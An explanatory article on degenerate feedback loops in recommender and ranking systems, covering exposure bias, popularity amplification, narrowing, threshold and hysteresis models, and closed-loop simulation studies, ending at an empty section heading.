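# Degenerate feedback loops in recommender and ranking systems

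## What is a degenerate feedback loop in a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, posts, products or songs, for each user, usually by predicted engagement. It learns from engagement data, such as clicks, watch time and purchases. Most of this engagement is a response to items the system showed users, so the system's past choices help produce the data behind its future ones, creating a feedback loop. The loop is degenerate when the system's influence on its own training data pushes exposure, popularity or tastes ever further in one direction.

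Any recommender that retrains on its own logs creates this kind of loop. Many of these loops may be harmless, because an early error can either fade or grow, depending on the model and its users.

### One trip round the loop

A video app with ten million videos cannot score them all while a viewer waits. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how YouTube handled this by running two models in sequence. Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the first step cuts the catalogue to a few hundred candidates, and that it can be rough because it only selects videos and does not rank them. A slower model then scores each candidate.

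The score is a prediction of engagement. Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. Platforms use it because they can measure it as soon as they show an item, whereas nobody can trace whether Ana still uses the app next year to a single recommendation. YouTube, for example, has used expected watch time. If Ana has a 40% chance of clicking on a video and would then watch for five minutes, the video scores 2.0 minutes. X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Mintlify's *Welcome to the X For You Feed Algorithm* describes a ranking model that estimates the probability that a user will take each of more than a dozen actions, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes, replies and reposts raise a post's score,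 while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.

Roughly speaking, most large platforms base these predictions on how users similar to Ana engaged with items similar to this one, judging similarity mainly from past behaviour. Other people's clicks therefore affect Ana's list, and her clicks affect theirs.

The app sorts the candidates by score, makes some adjustments, such as keeping one creator from filling the screen, and shows Ana the top of the list. It logs whether she clicks or scrolls past. Later the company retrains the model on new data that includes Ana's responses, and the retrained model produces her next list.

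For example, the model might predict that Ana will watch a baking video for 2.0 minutes and a chess video for 1.9, when her list has room for only one of them. The system shows her the baking video, and she watches for three minutes. After retraining, the estimate for baking rises to, say, 2.3 minutes, while the estimate for chess stays at 1.9 because there is no new data about chess. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.4 minutes, and her next list has more baking in it.

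Ana might have watched four minutes of chess if the system had shown it to her, but the log has no record of what she would have done. If the baking video had bored her, its estimate would have dropped below chess's 1.9, and the system would have shown her chess. Showing only the top-scoring items therefore tends to correct overestimates but leave underestimates uncorrected.

### Why the log is not a neutral sample

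Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of more than 180 papers, stress that engagement data are observational. No experimenter assigned videos to viewers at random, and people could respond only to what reached them. The chance that the log contains a click on a given item is a product of two factors:

P(click) = P(shown) × P(click, if shown)

The first factor is exposure, meaning what the system shows a user rather than what the user then chooses, and last month's model largely determined it. The model needs to learn the second factor.

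Say the app showed the baking video to 1,000 people, of whom 100 clicked, and the chess video to 10 people, of whom 2 clicked. Baking has fifty times as many clicks, but chess has the higher click rate, 20% against 10%, though ten showings are far too few to trust. A travel video that the app showed to nobody has no clicks and no click rate, since zero divided by zero is undefined. Training methods that treat a missing click as dislike would treat people who never saw the travel video the same as people who saw the baking or chess video and didn't click. Chen and colleagues call the resulting error exposure bias. A person who didn't click an item may have been uninterested in it or may never have known it existed.

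Counting how often each item was shown helps, but other distortions remain. People click more on items near the top of a list, so a click on the first item is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth. People also choose which items to rate. Chen and colleagues cite a survey by Marlin and colleagues that compared users' ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items users had picked. When users chose, they mostly rated things they liked, and they were more likely to rate items they found very good or very bad. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023), which discusses a set of film ratings widely used to test recommenders, concludes that interactions on a platform with a recommender have a fundamentally different distribution from interactions without one. A log of such interactions cannot show by itself what people would have chosen without recommendations.

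A company can also use evidence from outside its own recommendations. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* describes a model trained on all watches, including those of videos embedded on other sites, because YouTube's engineers feared that new videos would otherwise struggle to surface. Another option is exploration, which means showing some items that the model does not rank highest in order to learn about them. If Ana's app occasionally recommended chess, its estimate of 1.9 minutes would soon start to move towards four. The drawback is that the model currently expects the explored item to do worse than its top-ranked one.

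### Popularity, narrowing and changed tastes

People who worry about these loops often conflate three effects that can occur separately. Popularity amplification means that popular items receive a larger share of the whole audience's attention than they would without the recommender. Individual narrowing is a fall over time in the variety of items that one user sees or chooses. Preference shift is a change in what a user wants or believes, rather than in what the system shows.

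Popularity amplification calls for a measure of concentration, and the usual one is the Gini coefficient. It runs from 0, when every item gets the same attention, to 1, when a single item gets all of it. To calculate it, take the difference in views between every pair of items, add up the differences, and divide by the number of items times the total number of views. Four videos with 10, 10, 20 and 60 views have differences of 0, 10, 50, 10, 50 and 40, which sum to 160. Dividing by 4 × 100 gives 0.4. (With so few videos the scale stops short of 1: all 100 views on one video would give 0.75. In a large catalogue the ceiling is very close to 1.)

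Researchers can measure the variety in one person's viewing with entropy, which is highest when the viewing is spread evenly over categories. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each category's share of the viewing and H is in bits. Suppose Ana gives half her viewing to baking, a quarter to chess and an eighth each to football and travel. Her entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. It would be 2 bits if she split her viewing evenly over the four categories, and 0 if she watched only baking.

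The effects can occur separately, as in a toy platform with four channels and four viewers. Each viewer watches ten videos a week, and a viewer with two channels in the table watches five from each.

| Case | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Weekly views (baking, chess, football, travel) | Gini | Entropy of each viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | baking, chess | chess, football | football, travel | travel, baking | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1 bit |
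| Popularity amplification only | baking, chess | baking, chess | baking, chess | baking, chess | 20, 20, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Individual narrowing only | baking | chess | football | travel | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Preference shift only | football, travel | chess, football | baking, chess | travel, baking | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the second row, the recommender offers everyone the two channels with the most all-time views. Attention concentrates, and although each person still watches two channels, all four now watch the same two, which is called homogenisation. Carla would go back to football and travel if the feed offered them. In the third row, each viewer watches only one channel, and no channel has gained or lost views. The viewers' tastes have not changed, but the feed no longer offers half of what they like.

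In the last row, Ana and Carla have exchanged tastes, but neither measure changes. Even the records of who watched what would look the same if the app had only exchanged their feeds. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to offer Ana all four channels side by side and see what she picks.

Measured narrowing also depends on how detailed the researcher's categories are, so a figure for narrowing is hard to interpret without knowing them. If Ana drops cakes and pastries for sourdough, her entropy over "baking, chess, football, travel" stays the same, but it falls over categories that separate kinds of baking. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) cites work on real data by Sukiennik and colleagues in which the filter bubble grew stronger as the classification of items became more detailed.

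### From "filter bubble" to "degenerate feedback loop"

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and popularised it in a 2011 book of that title. He feared that personalised search results and feeds would show each person their own selection of information and cut them off from opposing views. The related term "echo chamber" is associated with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and describes people who mostly encounter political opinions like their own and become more firmly convinced of their views as a result.

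Engineers approached feedback loops as a maintenance problem. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) listed hidden feedback loops among the risks that make machine-learning systems expensive to maintain. The paper distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as in Ana's app. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other indirectly through the world, which is harder to detect.

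The term "degenerate feedback loop" comes from *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper models a user's interest as a quantity that may shift with each exposure, and calls it degenerate if it moves without limit from where it began. It also distinguishes two older terms. "Filter bubble" refers only to the recommender's selection of limited content for a user, while "echo chamber" refers to the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest, which may grow stronger or weaker.

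Other authors do not keep to this division. According to *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, media scholars use "echo chambers" and information-retrieval scholars use "filter bubbles" for the same phenomenon. Anwar and colleagues, whom *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* also cites, distinguish filter bubbles from homogeneity because bubbles can occur with high or low diversity between users. The table includes both cases: viewers with one channel each who share nothing, and viewers with identical menus. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) reports the criticism that "filter bubble" lacks empirical specificity and rests on inconsistent findings. Some of that inconsistency may come from the term itself, because one team can measure exposure and another belief, and both can report on "filter bubbles."

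### Why the loop is hard to observe

The companies that run the platforms hold most of the data. According to *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), a proper study of the loop would need to record the recommendations users received, their reactions, and the retraining that followed, for every cycle. Typical datasets contain only the reactions. An outsider who sees Ana watching more and more baking videos cannot tell whether she looked for them or the feed stopped offering anything else, and does not know how often the company retrained the model in the meantime. Experiments could settle such questions, but they require direct access to users and to the recommender, which the company has to grant. In his March 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan wrote that he knew of only two published studies in which major platform companies had looked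 at the effects of their own algorithms.

To measure a recommender's effect, researchers also need people who use the same platform without it, and hardly anybody does where the recommended feed is the main screen. In an experiment by Huszár and colleagues that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, Twitter showed some users posts from the accounts they followed in reverse-chronological order and gave others the personalised timeline. Even the chronological group was not wholly unaffected by ranking, because the people they followed might themselves have been reading ranked feeds, passing on what they found there and learning which posts did well. Such a comparison can measure what ranking does to one person's screen, but it will miss much of what the loop has already done to the platform that both groups share.

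## When does the loop settle, drift to an extreme or jump?

Whether a loop runs away depends mostly on its feedback strength, which is the size of a small deviation after one pass round the loop divided by its size before. The deviation grows if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose an accident puts ten extra baking videos into Ana's feed this week. If her response leads the retrained model to recommend eight extra next week and 6.4 the week after, the feedback strength is 0.8 and the excess shrinks. If the model recommends twelve extra and then 14.4, the feedback strength is 1.2 and the excess grows.

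Where the loop ends up depends on what feeds back and how people respond, and can't be determined from the strength of the feedback alone. Growth has to stop somewhere because a feed has a limited number of places. Theorists have modelled loops that run through one user's taste, a category's share of the feed, a set of training data and the opinions of a population. They predict different outcomes largely because they assume different things about people.

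### A user whose tastes move

In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a user's interest in an item, μ, is positive for liking and negative for dislike. In the simplest version, each showing changes it linearly:

μ(t+1) = (1 + k) · μ(t) + b

Here b is a constant push, k sets how much the change depends on her present interest, and 1 + k is the feedback strength. The paper's simulations convert interest, μ, into a chance of clicking with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−μ), so an interest of 0.5 means a 62% chance.

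If b = 0 and k = +0.02, each showing raises the user's current interest by 2%. Starting from 0.5, her interest reaches 0.5 × 1.02^100 = 3.62 after 100 showings, and she clicks 97% of the time. If k = −0.02 instead, her interest shrinks to 0.5 × 0.98^100 = 0.07 over the same 100 showings and her chance of clicking falls to 52%, which is close to indifference in this model.

A non-zero b shifts the point from which interest drifts away. That point is −b/k, so it lies at 1 when k = 0.02 and b = −0.02. After 100 showings, a user who starts at 1.5 reaches 4.62, a strong liking. A user who starts with a mild liking of 0.5 falls to −2.62 and clicks 7% of the time.

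Real users are less regular, so the paper also lets each change contain chance. It then defines two grades of degeneracy, both of which must hold with probability 1:

- weak degeneracy: lim sup |μ(t) − μ(0)| = ∞, so that interest passes any bound at some time but may come back;
- strong degeneracy: lim |μ(t) − μ(0)| = ∞, so that interest leaves for good.

The first theorem guarantees weak degeneracy if an upward step always has some chance of happening at or above a certain level of interest, and a downward step always has some chance at or below that same level. A technical continuity condition must also hold. The second theorem guarantees strong degeneracy, with interest going to +∞ or −∞, if two more conditions hold. Steps must have a maximum size, and the average step must be greater than some fixed ε > 0 once interest is high enough and less than −ε once it is low enough.

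The first theorem's condition is so weak that its conclusion is not very alarming. A number that goes up or down by one on the toss of a fair coin meets the condition without any feedback. So does a user whose interest keeps returning to zero, provided there is always some chance of a step away. Given unlimited time, her interest will pass any bound, but that could take far longer than a lifetime. The second theorem does describe a runaway, because it requires one more baking video to raise Ana's interest by at least ε on average, however much she already loves baking. If she gets bored after the fiftieth video, the theorem no longer applies to her.

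### Why good prediction speeds it up

Jiang and colleagues then simulated one user and a catalogue of 100 items. The recommender showed five items per step for 5,000 steps, and they averaged 30 runs. A click raised the user's interest in an item by an amount δ, different for each item, and a missed click lowered it by δ. They compared five ways of choosing the items, here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest:

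1. The optimal oracle knows every item's δ and shows the five highest.
2. The oracle knows the user's current interest in every item and shows the five she likes most.
3. Thompson sampling learns from clicks. It keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one at random from each range and shows the items with the highest draws.
4. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, also learns from clicks, but it gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown and always tries new items first.
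5. The random recommender picks five items by lot.

Under every method except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

The oracle causes fast degeneration because it shows the user items she is likely to click, each click raises her interest, and the same items come top again at the next step. The random recommender shows any given item only once in twenty steps on average, and the two learning methods use some of their recommendations to find out what she likes. Yet the oracle is not the fastest, because it can get stuck on items that she likes now but whose δ is small. Adding a little random noise to its scores sped up degeneration, since chance brought up faster-moving items that then stayed at the top. Larger amounts slowed it down again. The paper's argument that perfect prediction with greedy selection degenerates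 fastest therefore depends on what it calls the surfacing assumption, that the fastest-growing interests eventually reach the top of the list.

The paper's claim that interest in every item must go to an extreme is too strong. The paper drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so δ is negative for about half the items. For those items, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, which pulls interest back towards zero. The second theorem does not cover this case.

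A growing catalogue can stop the runaway because a user's interest in an item changes only when the item is shown. If no item is shown more than 100 times, interest in it can change at most 100 times, which limits how far it can drift. With five places to fill at each step, keeping to that cap requires one new item every twenty steps indefinitely, which is the paper's reason for requiring at least linear growth. The recommender must also use the new items. In runs of 10,000 steps, both oracles degenerated at every rate of growth because they kept returning to the same favourites. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating when the catalogue grew linearly, from 100 items to about 50,000. For the random recommender and UCB, growth to only 600 items was enough to prevent degeneration, although UCB's curve still sloped slightly upwards.

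The model contains a single user, and her interest in one item has no effect on her interest in another. The paper also notes that nobody observes interest directly, so a test on real people would need a stand-in for it.

### What a threshold is

An invented rule, which is not a model of any platform, shows what it means for a loop to have a threshold. Let x be baking's share of Ana's feed, with everything else taking the remainder, and let each round of retraining turn x into

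x^a / (x^a + (1 − x)^a)

The exponent a sets how strongly the ranking favors the leader. At a = 1, the leader's share stays the same. Above 1 it grows each round, and below 1 it shrinks. Near an even split, a is also the feedback strength. If baking has a 55% share, one round at a = 1.2 moves it from 5 points above an even split to 6, and one round at a = 0.8 moves it from 5 to 4.

| a | Exposure split evenly | Feedback strength near 50% | Share after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the end |
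|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 0.8 | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0.98 | none | 0.98 | 54.1% | 50.7% | 50% |
| 1.02 | none | 1.02 | 56.1% | 81.1% | 100% |
| 1.2 | none | 1.2 | 77.6% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.96 | 53.3% | 50.1% | 50% |

All rows start at 55%. After ten rounds, the share is 54.1% with a = 0.98 and 56.1% with a = 1.02, and any noise in the data would make the two loops impossible to tell apart. The first is moving back to an even split, while the second is moving toward a feed of only baking. The end state changes sharply as a passes 1, but Ana would see no sudden change in either case.

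A change that happens suddenly in time is different from an end state that changes sharply as a parameter passes a threshold, though people who talk about tipping points often confuse the two. A system well past its threshold moves fast. At a = 3, baking goes from 55% to 99.6% in three rounds. Just past the threshold, the change is slow and roughly continuous (gradual drift), even though the system is moving to a different regime. Sudden change can also happen without any threshold. If the company rewrites its ranking formula and baking's share rises ten points the next day, that may be an ordinary response to a large change in the input. The speed of a change is therefore not enough to tell whether the regime has changed.

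Now suppose the app splits 20% of its exposure evenly between baking and everything else, whatever the model predicts. The model then controls only 80% of exposure, so the feedback strength near an even split falls to 0.8 × a and the threshold rises from a = 1 to a = 1.25. At a = 1.2, baking's share used to climb to 100%, but now it returns to 50%. Above the new threshold, baking's share settles at 71% for a = 1.3 and 84% for a = 1.5 instead of reaching 100%.

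Spreading exposure around does not help in every model. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024) models a system in which recommendations influence both users' tastes and what creators make. From almost every starting point, the system ends up with either everybody alike or two opposed camps, and stays there, even if every item always has some chance of being shown. Jiang and colleagues' random recommender also pushes tastes outwards, though slowly. In both models, people's tastes respond to whatever they see, so a varied feed still moves them. In the invented rule, by contrast, equal exposure pulls the share back towards the middle every round.

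### When retraining settles

The invented rule treats retraining as a fixed formula. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied retraining as engineers actually do it and asked when it settles. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

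Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is running. Each retraining looks for the parameters that best fit the data collected under the previous model:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it helps produce gives back the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The other two quantities describe the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change, and γ is the minimum amount by which the loss curves upwards.

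The central theorem shows that retraining two models leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were before. This factor is an upper limit on the feedback strength. If ε < γ/β, the factor is below 1, so each retraining brings the models closer together, and they converge on a single stable model from any starting point. Retraining therefore settles if the data do not react too strongly to the model.

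The paper's biased-coin example can be adapted to two types of viewer. Without any influence from the app, 60% of the first type and 40% of the second click on baking videos, so each type is 10 points from 50%. Suppose that for every point the model's prediction for a type is above or below 50%, that type's click rate shifts 0.3 points in the same direction from its uninfluenced level. After the first model comes out, 63% of the first type click. The rate rises to 63.9% after the second model and 64.2% after the third, and it settles at 64.3%. Retraining has then converged, and the model's predictions match the click rates exactly. But each type is now 14.3 points from 50% instead of 10, so convergence doesn't prove that the loop had no effect.

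The stable model also does not have the smallest errors. In this example, the model with the lowest average squared error predicts 75% for the first type, which brings their actual click rate to 67.5%. Its predictions are too extreme, but they make people more predictable, which reduces the average error by more than the extreme predictions add. Ordinary retraining does not find this model because each round treats the latest data as given, but a system that took its own influence into account could.

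If the condition fails, the model may jump back and forth instead of drifting to an extreme. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which every outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so with retraining the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes a case with no stable point. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), convergence is no longer guaranteed if any one of the three assumptions fails.

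The theorem is hard to apply to a recommender that uses a neural network, because the network's loss generally does not have the single-bowl shape that γ describes. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines sensitivity differently so that it can drop the assumption that the loss is convex in the parameters.

The other, more serious difficulty is that Perdomo and colleagues assume D(θ) stays fixed, so running the same model in January and in June produces the same kind of data. If five months of baking videos have changed Ana's tastes, the same model will produce different data in June. Jiang and colleagues assume that tastes do change in this way, so the convergence theorem does not rule out the runaway they describe. The model's parameters could look settled for months while users' tastes drifted.

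### Feeds that remember

Most worry about filter bubbles concerns whole populations, in which people respond to one another as well as to their feeds. *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information* (De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano, 2020) adds a personalised feed to a standard model from physics. Each of N people holds one of two opinions. At every step the model picks one person at random. With probability λ she copies her feed, which tends to show the opinion she has held most often so far. Otherwise she copies the opinion of another person picked at random. Without the feed, any finite population ends in complete agreement by chance alone.

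The feed can keep a minority opinion from disappearing. Suppose λ = 0.2, the majority is 55%, and someone's feed has settled on the minority view. She takes that view from her feed 20% of the time and from other people another 0.8 × 45% = 36% of the time. She therefore chooses it 56% of the time, and her feed stays as it is. With a majority of 70%, the total drops to 44%, so she mostly picks the majority view and her feed eventually switches to it. The break-even point is a majority of 62.5%. In general, for her feed to switch, the majority's lead over the minority, as a fraction of the population, must exceed λ/(1 − λ), which is impossible once λ reaches one half.

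Chance determines whether a majority gets that far before the feeds lock in, and leads that arise by chance are proportionally smaller in large populations. The model therefore usually ends in two lasting camps above a critical population size. For feeds that adapt quickly and λ below one half, this size is (1 − λ)²/λ⁶, which is 810,000 people at λ = 0.1, 10,000 at λ = 0.2 and 88 at λ = 0.4.

The critical values in the two-opinion model mark "a crossover and not a sharp transition", as the paper puts it, because the argument rests on random fluctuations. In its simulations, the fraction of runs that end in agreement falls gradually as the population grows. *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano, 2022), a follow-up with many opinions instead of two, found that the switch between agreement and lasting camps gets sharper in larger populations.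 With 10,000 people who each started with a random choice among 10,000 opinions, runs still reached agreement at λ = 0.04, only some did at 0.05 and none did at 0.08. In very large populations, though, the fraction of opinions that survive appears to rise continuously past the threshold, without a jump. The threshold falls towards zero as the population grows.

If the model were right, that last result would make a tipping point on a large platform rather unlikely. By the two-opinion formula, a platform with a billion users would be on the polarised side for any λ above about 3%, so it would probably have been there from the start, and strengthening the feed would not push it past a tipping point. But the model depends heavily on its assumptions that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else and that old choices never lose weight in the feed. With a quickly adapting feed, somebody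 who has chosen one opinion 300 more times than the other must make at least 300 choices the other way before her feed changes sides.

### Jumps, and thresholds that are not there

Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022) find a true jump in *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*. They adapt the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets, to a mixed population of humans and AI agents with yes-or-no opinions. Members of the population influence one another in pairs and in groups of three. When only the three-way influence operates and is equal for everyone, the average opinion m, on a scale from −1 to 1, satisfies m = tanh(K·m²), where K is the strength of that influence. The population stays evenly divided until K rises to about 2.016, when m jumps to 0.95 and about 97% hold the same view. For some settings, a small change in the proportion of AI agents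 causes a similar jump, but the proportion has no effect if all the three-way influences are equal.

This model contains no recommender and nothing that learns from data, and its equations give only the end state. The paper acknowledges that it ignores time completely. The result clearly shows an end state that changes sharply with a parameter, but it cannot show how long a real population would take to get there.

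A steep curve can also be mistaken for a threshold. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models human thinking, data quality and language model capability as three linked quantities, and claims that a healthy state loses its stability once people's reliance on AI passes a critical level. Its simulation locates that level where data quality changes most steeply, but many smooth curves have a steepest point, so this alone doesn't show a loss of stability. With reliance held constant, the equations as written are linear and have just one resting point, which is stable at every positive level of reliance. The outcome gets worse as reliance increases, but the system has no second state to fall into. The paper presents the model as conceptual and doesn't test it against data.

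### Hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis when it fails to return to its old state after the cause of a change is removed. This requires at least two stable states under the same conditions. The invented rule has them when a = 1.5 and 20% of exposure is spread evenly, since baking can then settle at either 16% or 84% of the feed. Suppose it has settled at 16% and the company promotes it for one round, which lifts it to 60%. After the promotion ends, the loop keeps raising baking's share until it settles at 84%. At a = 1.2, the effect of the same promotion would wear off because the only resting point is 50%. So although ending the promotion doesn't bring the share back down when a = 1.5, later weakening the loop by cutting a to 1.2 would bring it down toward 50%.

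In some systems even restoring the old setting is not enough. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, model people whose opinions lie between −1 and 1 and who average their views with those of their contacts. A recommender sends everyone the same message, u. People give it less weight the further it lies from what they already think, which is how the authors represent confirmation bias. When everybody agrees on an opinion x, it stays put if

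x = u · exp(−α(u − x)²)

where α sets how quickly people discount a distant message. With α = 4, there is only one such opinion as long as u is below 0.7835, namely x = u, and the message wins everyone over. Above that value a second stable opinion appears, far below the message, in what mathematicians call a fold bifurcation.

A population starts at 0 and receives a message of 0.9. Solving the equation gives a resting point of 0.05, so opinion hardly moves. When the message drops to 0.75, the resting point near 0 no longer exists, and opinion climbs until it meets the message. If the message then returns to 0.9 in small steps, opinion follows it to 0.9, although the same message originally left opinion at 0.05. According to the paper, a more aggressive message can therefore be counterproductive.

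The threshold here comes from the way people discount messages far from their own opinion. Without this discounting, a stronger message simply has a stronger effect. The recommender in the model sends a constant message and does not learn from the response, so the example explains hysteresis but does not show that a retraining loop has it. The move between two states can also be slow. If the message drops only to 0.78, just under the threshold, opinion eventually rises to 0.78, but near 0.22 it moves by less than 0.0025 per round.

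## What happens in simulations when a system retrains on its own effects?

The theoretical models leave out most of a platform so that they can be solved. A simulation can include hundreds of users, thousands of items and a working recommendation algorithm, because a computer calculates the feedback loop round by round. Researchers can also simulate the same period with and without the recommender, which nobody can do on a real platform.

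### How a closed-loop simulation works

A typical simulation trains a recommender on a real or invented log of who chose what. Simulated users then either take an item from the recommender's list, with a probability called the adoption rate, or choose according to a user choice model, which is a formula for what people would pick without help. The program adds their choices to the log and retrains the recommender on it at fixed intervals.

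Suppose Ana buys ten things a month and the adoption rate is 0.5. On average, five of her purchases come from the recommendation list and five from the choice model, but the log doesn't distinguish between them. The next version of the recommender therefore learns from all ten as if she had chosen them without recommendations. At an adoption rate of 0, the recommender has no influence on her, and at 1, every new entry in the log is something it suggested.

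The choice model matters as much as the recommender, but researchers rarely have data to check it against.

### Early results

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated users with known tastes so they could measure how well each recommendation suited its recipient. Each of the 100 users has a fixed utility for every item. Users know about 98% of that utility in advance, while the platform has no access to it. In each round, every user picks one new item based on its expected utility and its position in the list. To be chosen over the first item in the list, the tenth needs about 6.3 times the expected utility.

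The paper compared four ordinary algorithms with a random recommender and an ideal one with access to every user's true utilities. In one version, the researchers trained each algorithm once, after 50 rounds in which users saw new items at random, then ran it for 50 more. In the other, they started training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

Chaney and colleagues measured homogenisation with the Jaccard index, the number of items two people have both chosen divided by the number that either has chosen. If Ana and Ben have each watched ten videos and four are the same, the index is 4/16 = 0.25. The researchers paired each user with the person the algorithm treated as most similar, then subtracted the pair's index under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat even when a system serves them perfectly.

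After a single training, the pairs became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, all four algorithms pushed the overlap above that level, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility also tended to be more homogenised. The model holds tastes fixed, so none of these effects came from shifting preferences. Matrix factorisation, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from past choices, made users about as alike as an algorithm that matched items to users by their attributes, but it spread consumption less equally over the items, so similar homogenisation did not mean similar concentration.

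Both versions contain a recommender, so the difference between their results is fairly direct evidence that retraining itself matters. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the algorithms trained once started with five times as many rounds of unbiased data and could recommend only items from those rounds. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times per algorithm and training schedule, compared with ten runs in the original. Their numbers did not exactly match the original's, but they also found much stronger homogenisation with repeated training.

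In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real MovieLens ratings, given by 6,040 people to 3,706 films. They ran three algorithms for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users chose films from their recommendation lists, favouring those near the top, and the program generated a plausible rating for each choice and added it to the log. Under all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one user's list fell.

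The users' recorded genre profiles also drifted from their starting points, and women's drifted further than men's. Men had supplied three quarters of the ratings, so recommendations learned from all users pulled women's profiles towards a mostly male average. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

The rise in popularity is almost built into this simulation. Every new rating came from a recommendation, and the paper's derivation shows that the log's average popularity must rise whenever the recommended films are more popular than those already in the log. There was also no run in which users chose films for themselves. Another simulation, cited in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, varied four possible causes of popularity bias. The main causes were the unequal sizes of the items' natural audiences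 and the model's bias, rather than the closed loop. A film with a large audience can dominate the recommendation lists after the first training.

### Two years of shopping and listening

The most detailed recent simulation, in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), uses two logs of what people consumed. One contains Amazon purchases by 1,021 people across 1,448 items, which seem to be kinds of product, such as coffee, rather than individual products. The other contains Last.fm listening records for 366 people and 9,254 artists.

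The study tested eight algorithms. The simplest, ItemKNN, recommends items that often appear in people's histories alongside the user's earlier choices, and several of the others are neural networks. The study used the first six months of real data to set up and test each algorithm, then simulated 24 months at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, retraining the algorithm after each month. Simulated users who followed the recommender chose an item from a list of 20. Each simulated user consumed as many items each day as the real person had.

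On Amazon, attention generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. The effect was largest with SpectralCF, an algorithm that looks for broad patterns in the network linking users to items. With it, the collective Gini coefficient after two years was 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0 and 0.95 at a rate of 1. A Gini of 0.71 is equivalent to about 420 of the 1,448 items sharing all purchases equally, and 0.95 is equivalent to only about 72 doing so. In one example, when the adoption rate was raised from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee rose 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. Under SpectralCF and two other algorithms, the average overlap between users more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption.

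The same algorithms had much weaker effects on Last.fm. The collective Gini changed little with the adoption rate, and for most algorithms it was highest at the middle rates. Overlap between users rose by at most 15%. The most popular music gained almost no new listeners, and its extra plays came mainly from existing ones. ItemKNN even moved some listening towards obscure artists. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that the larger and more fragmented catalogue explains the weaker homogenisation.

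Concentration also grew more slowly as the months passed. The paper interprets this as a sign that the system was approaching saturation and would not diverge forever. That is probably right, but part of the slowdown comes from the measure. A Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1, so a system that has reached 0.95 has little room left to rise. The paper's definitions also suggest that the coefficient is calculated from a user's whole history. If so, the first simulated month adds to six months of data and the last adds to 29, so the same monthly behaviour would change the coefficient less and less.

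### The diversity paradox

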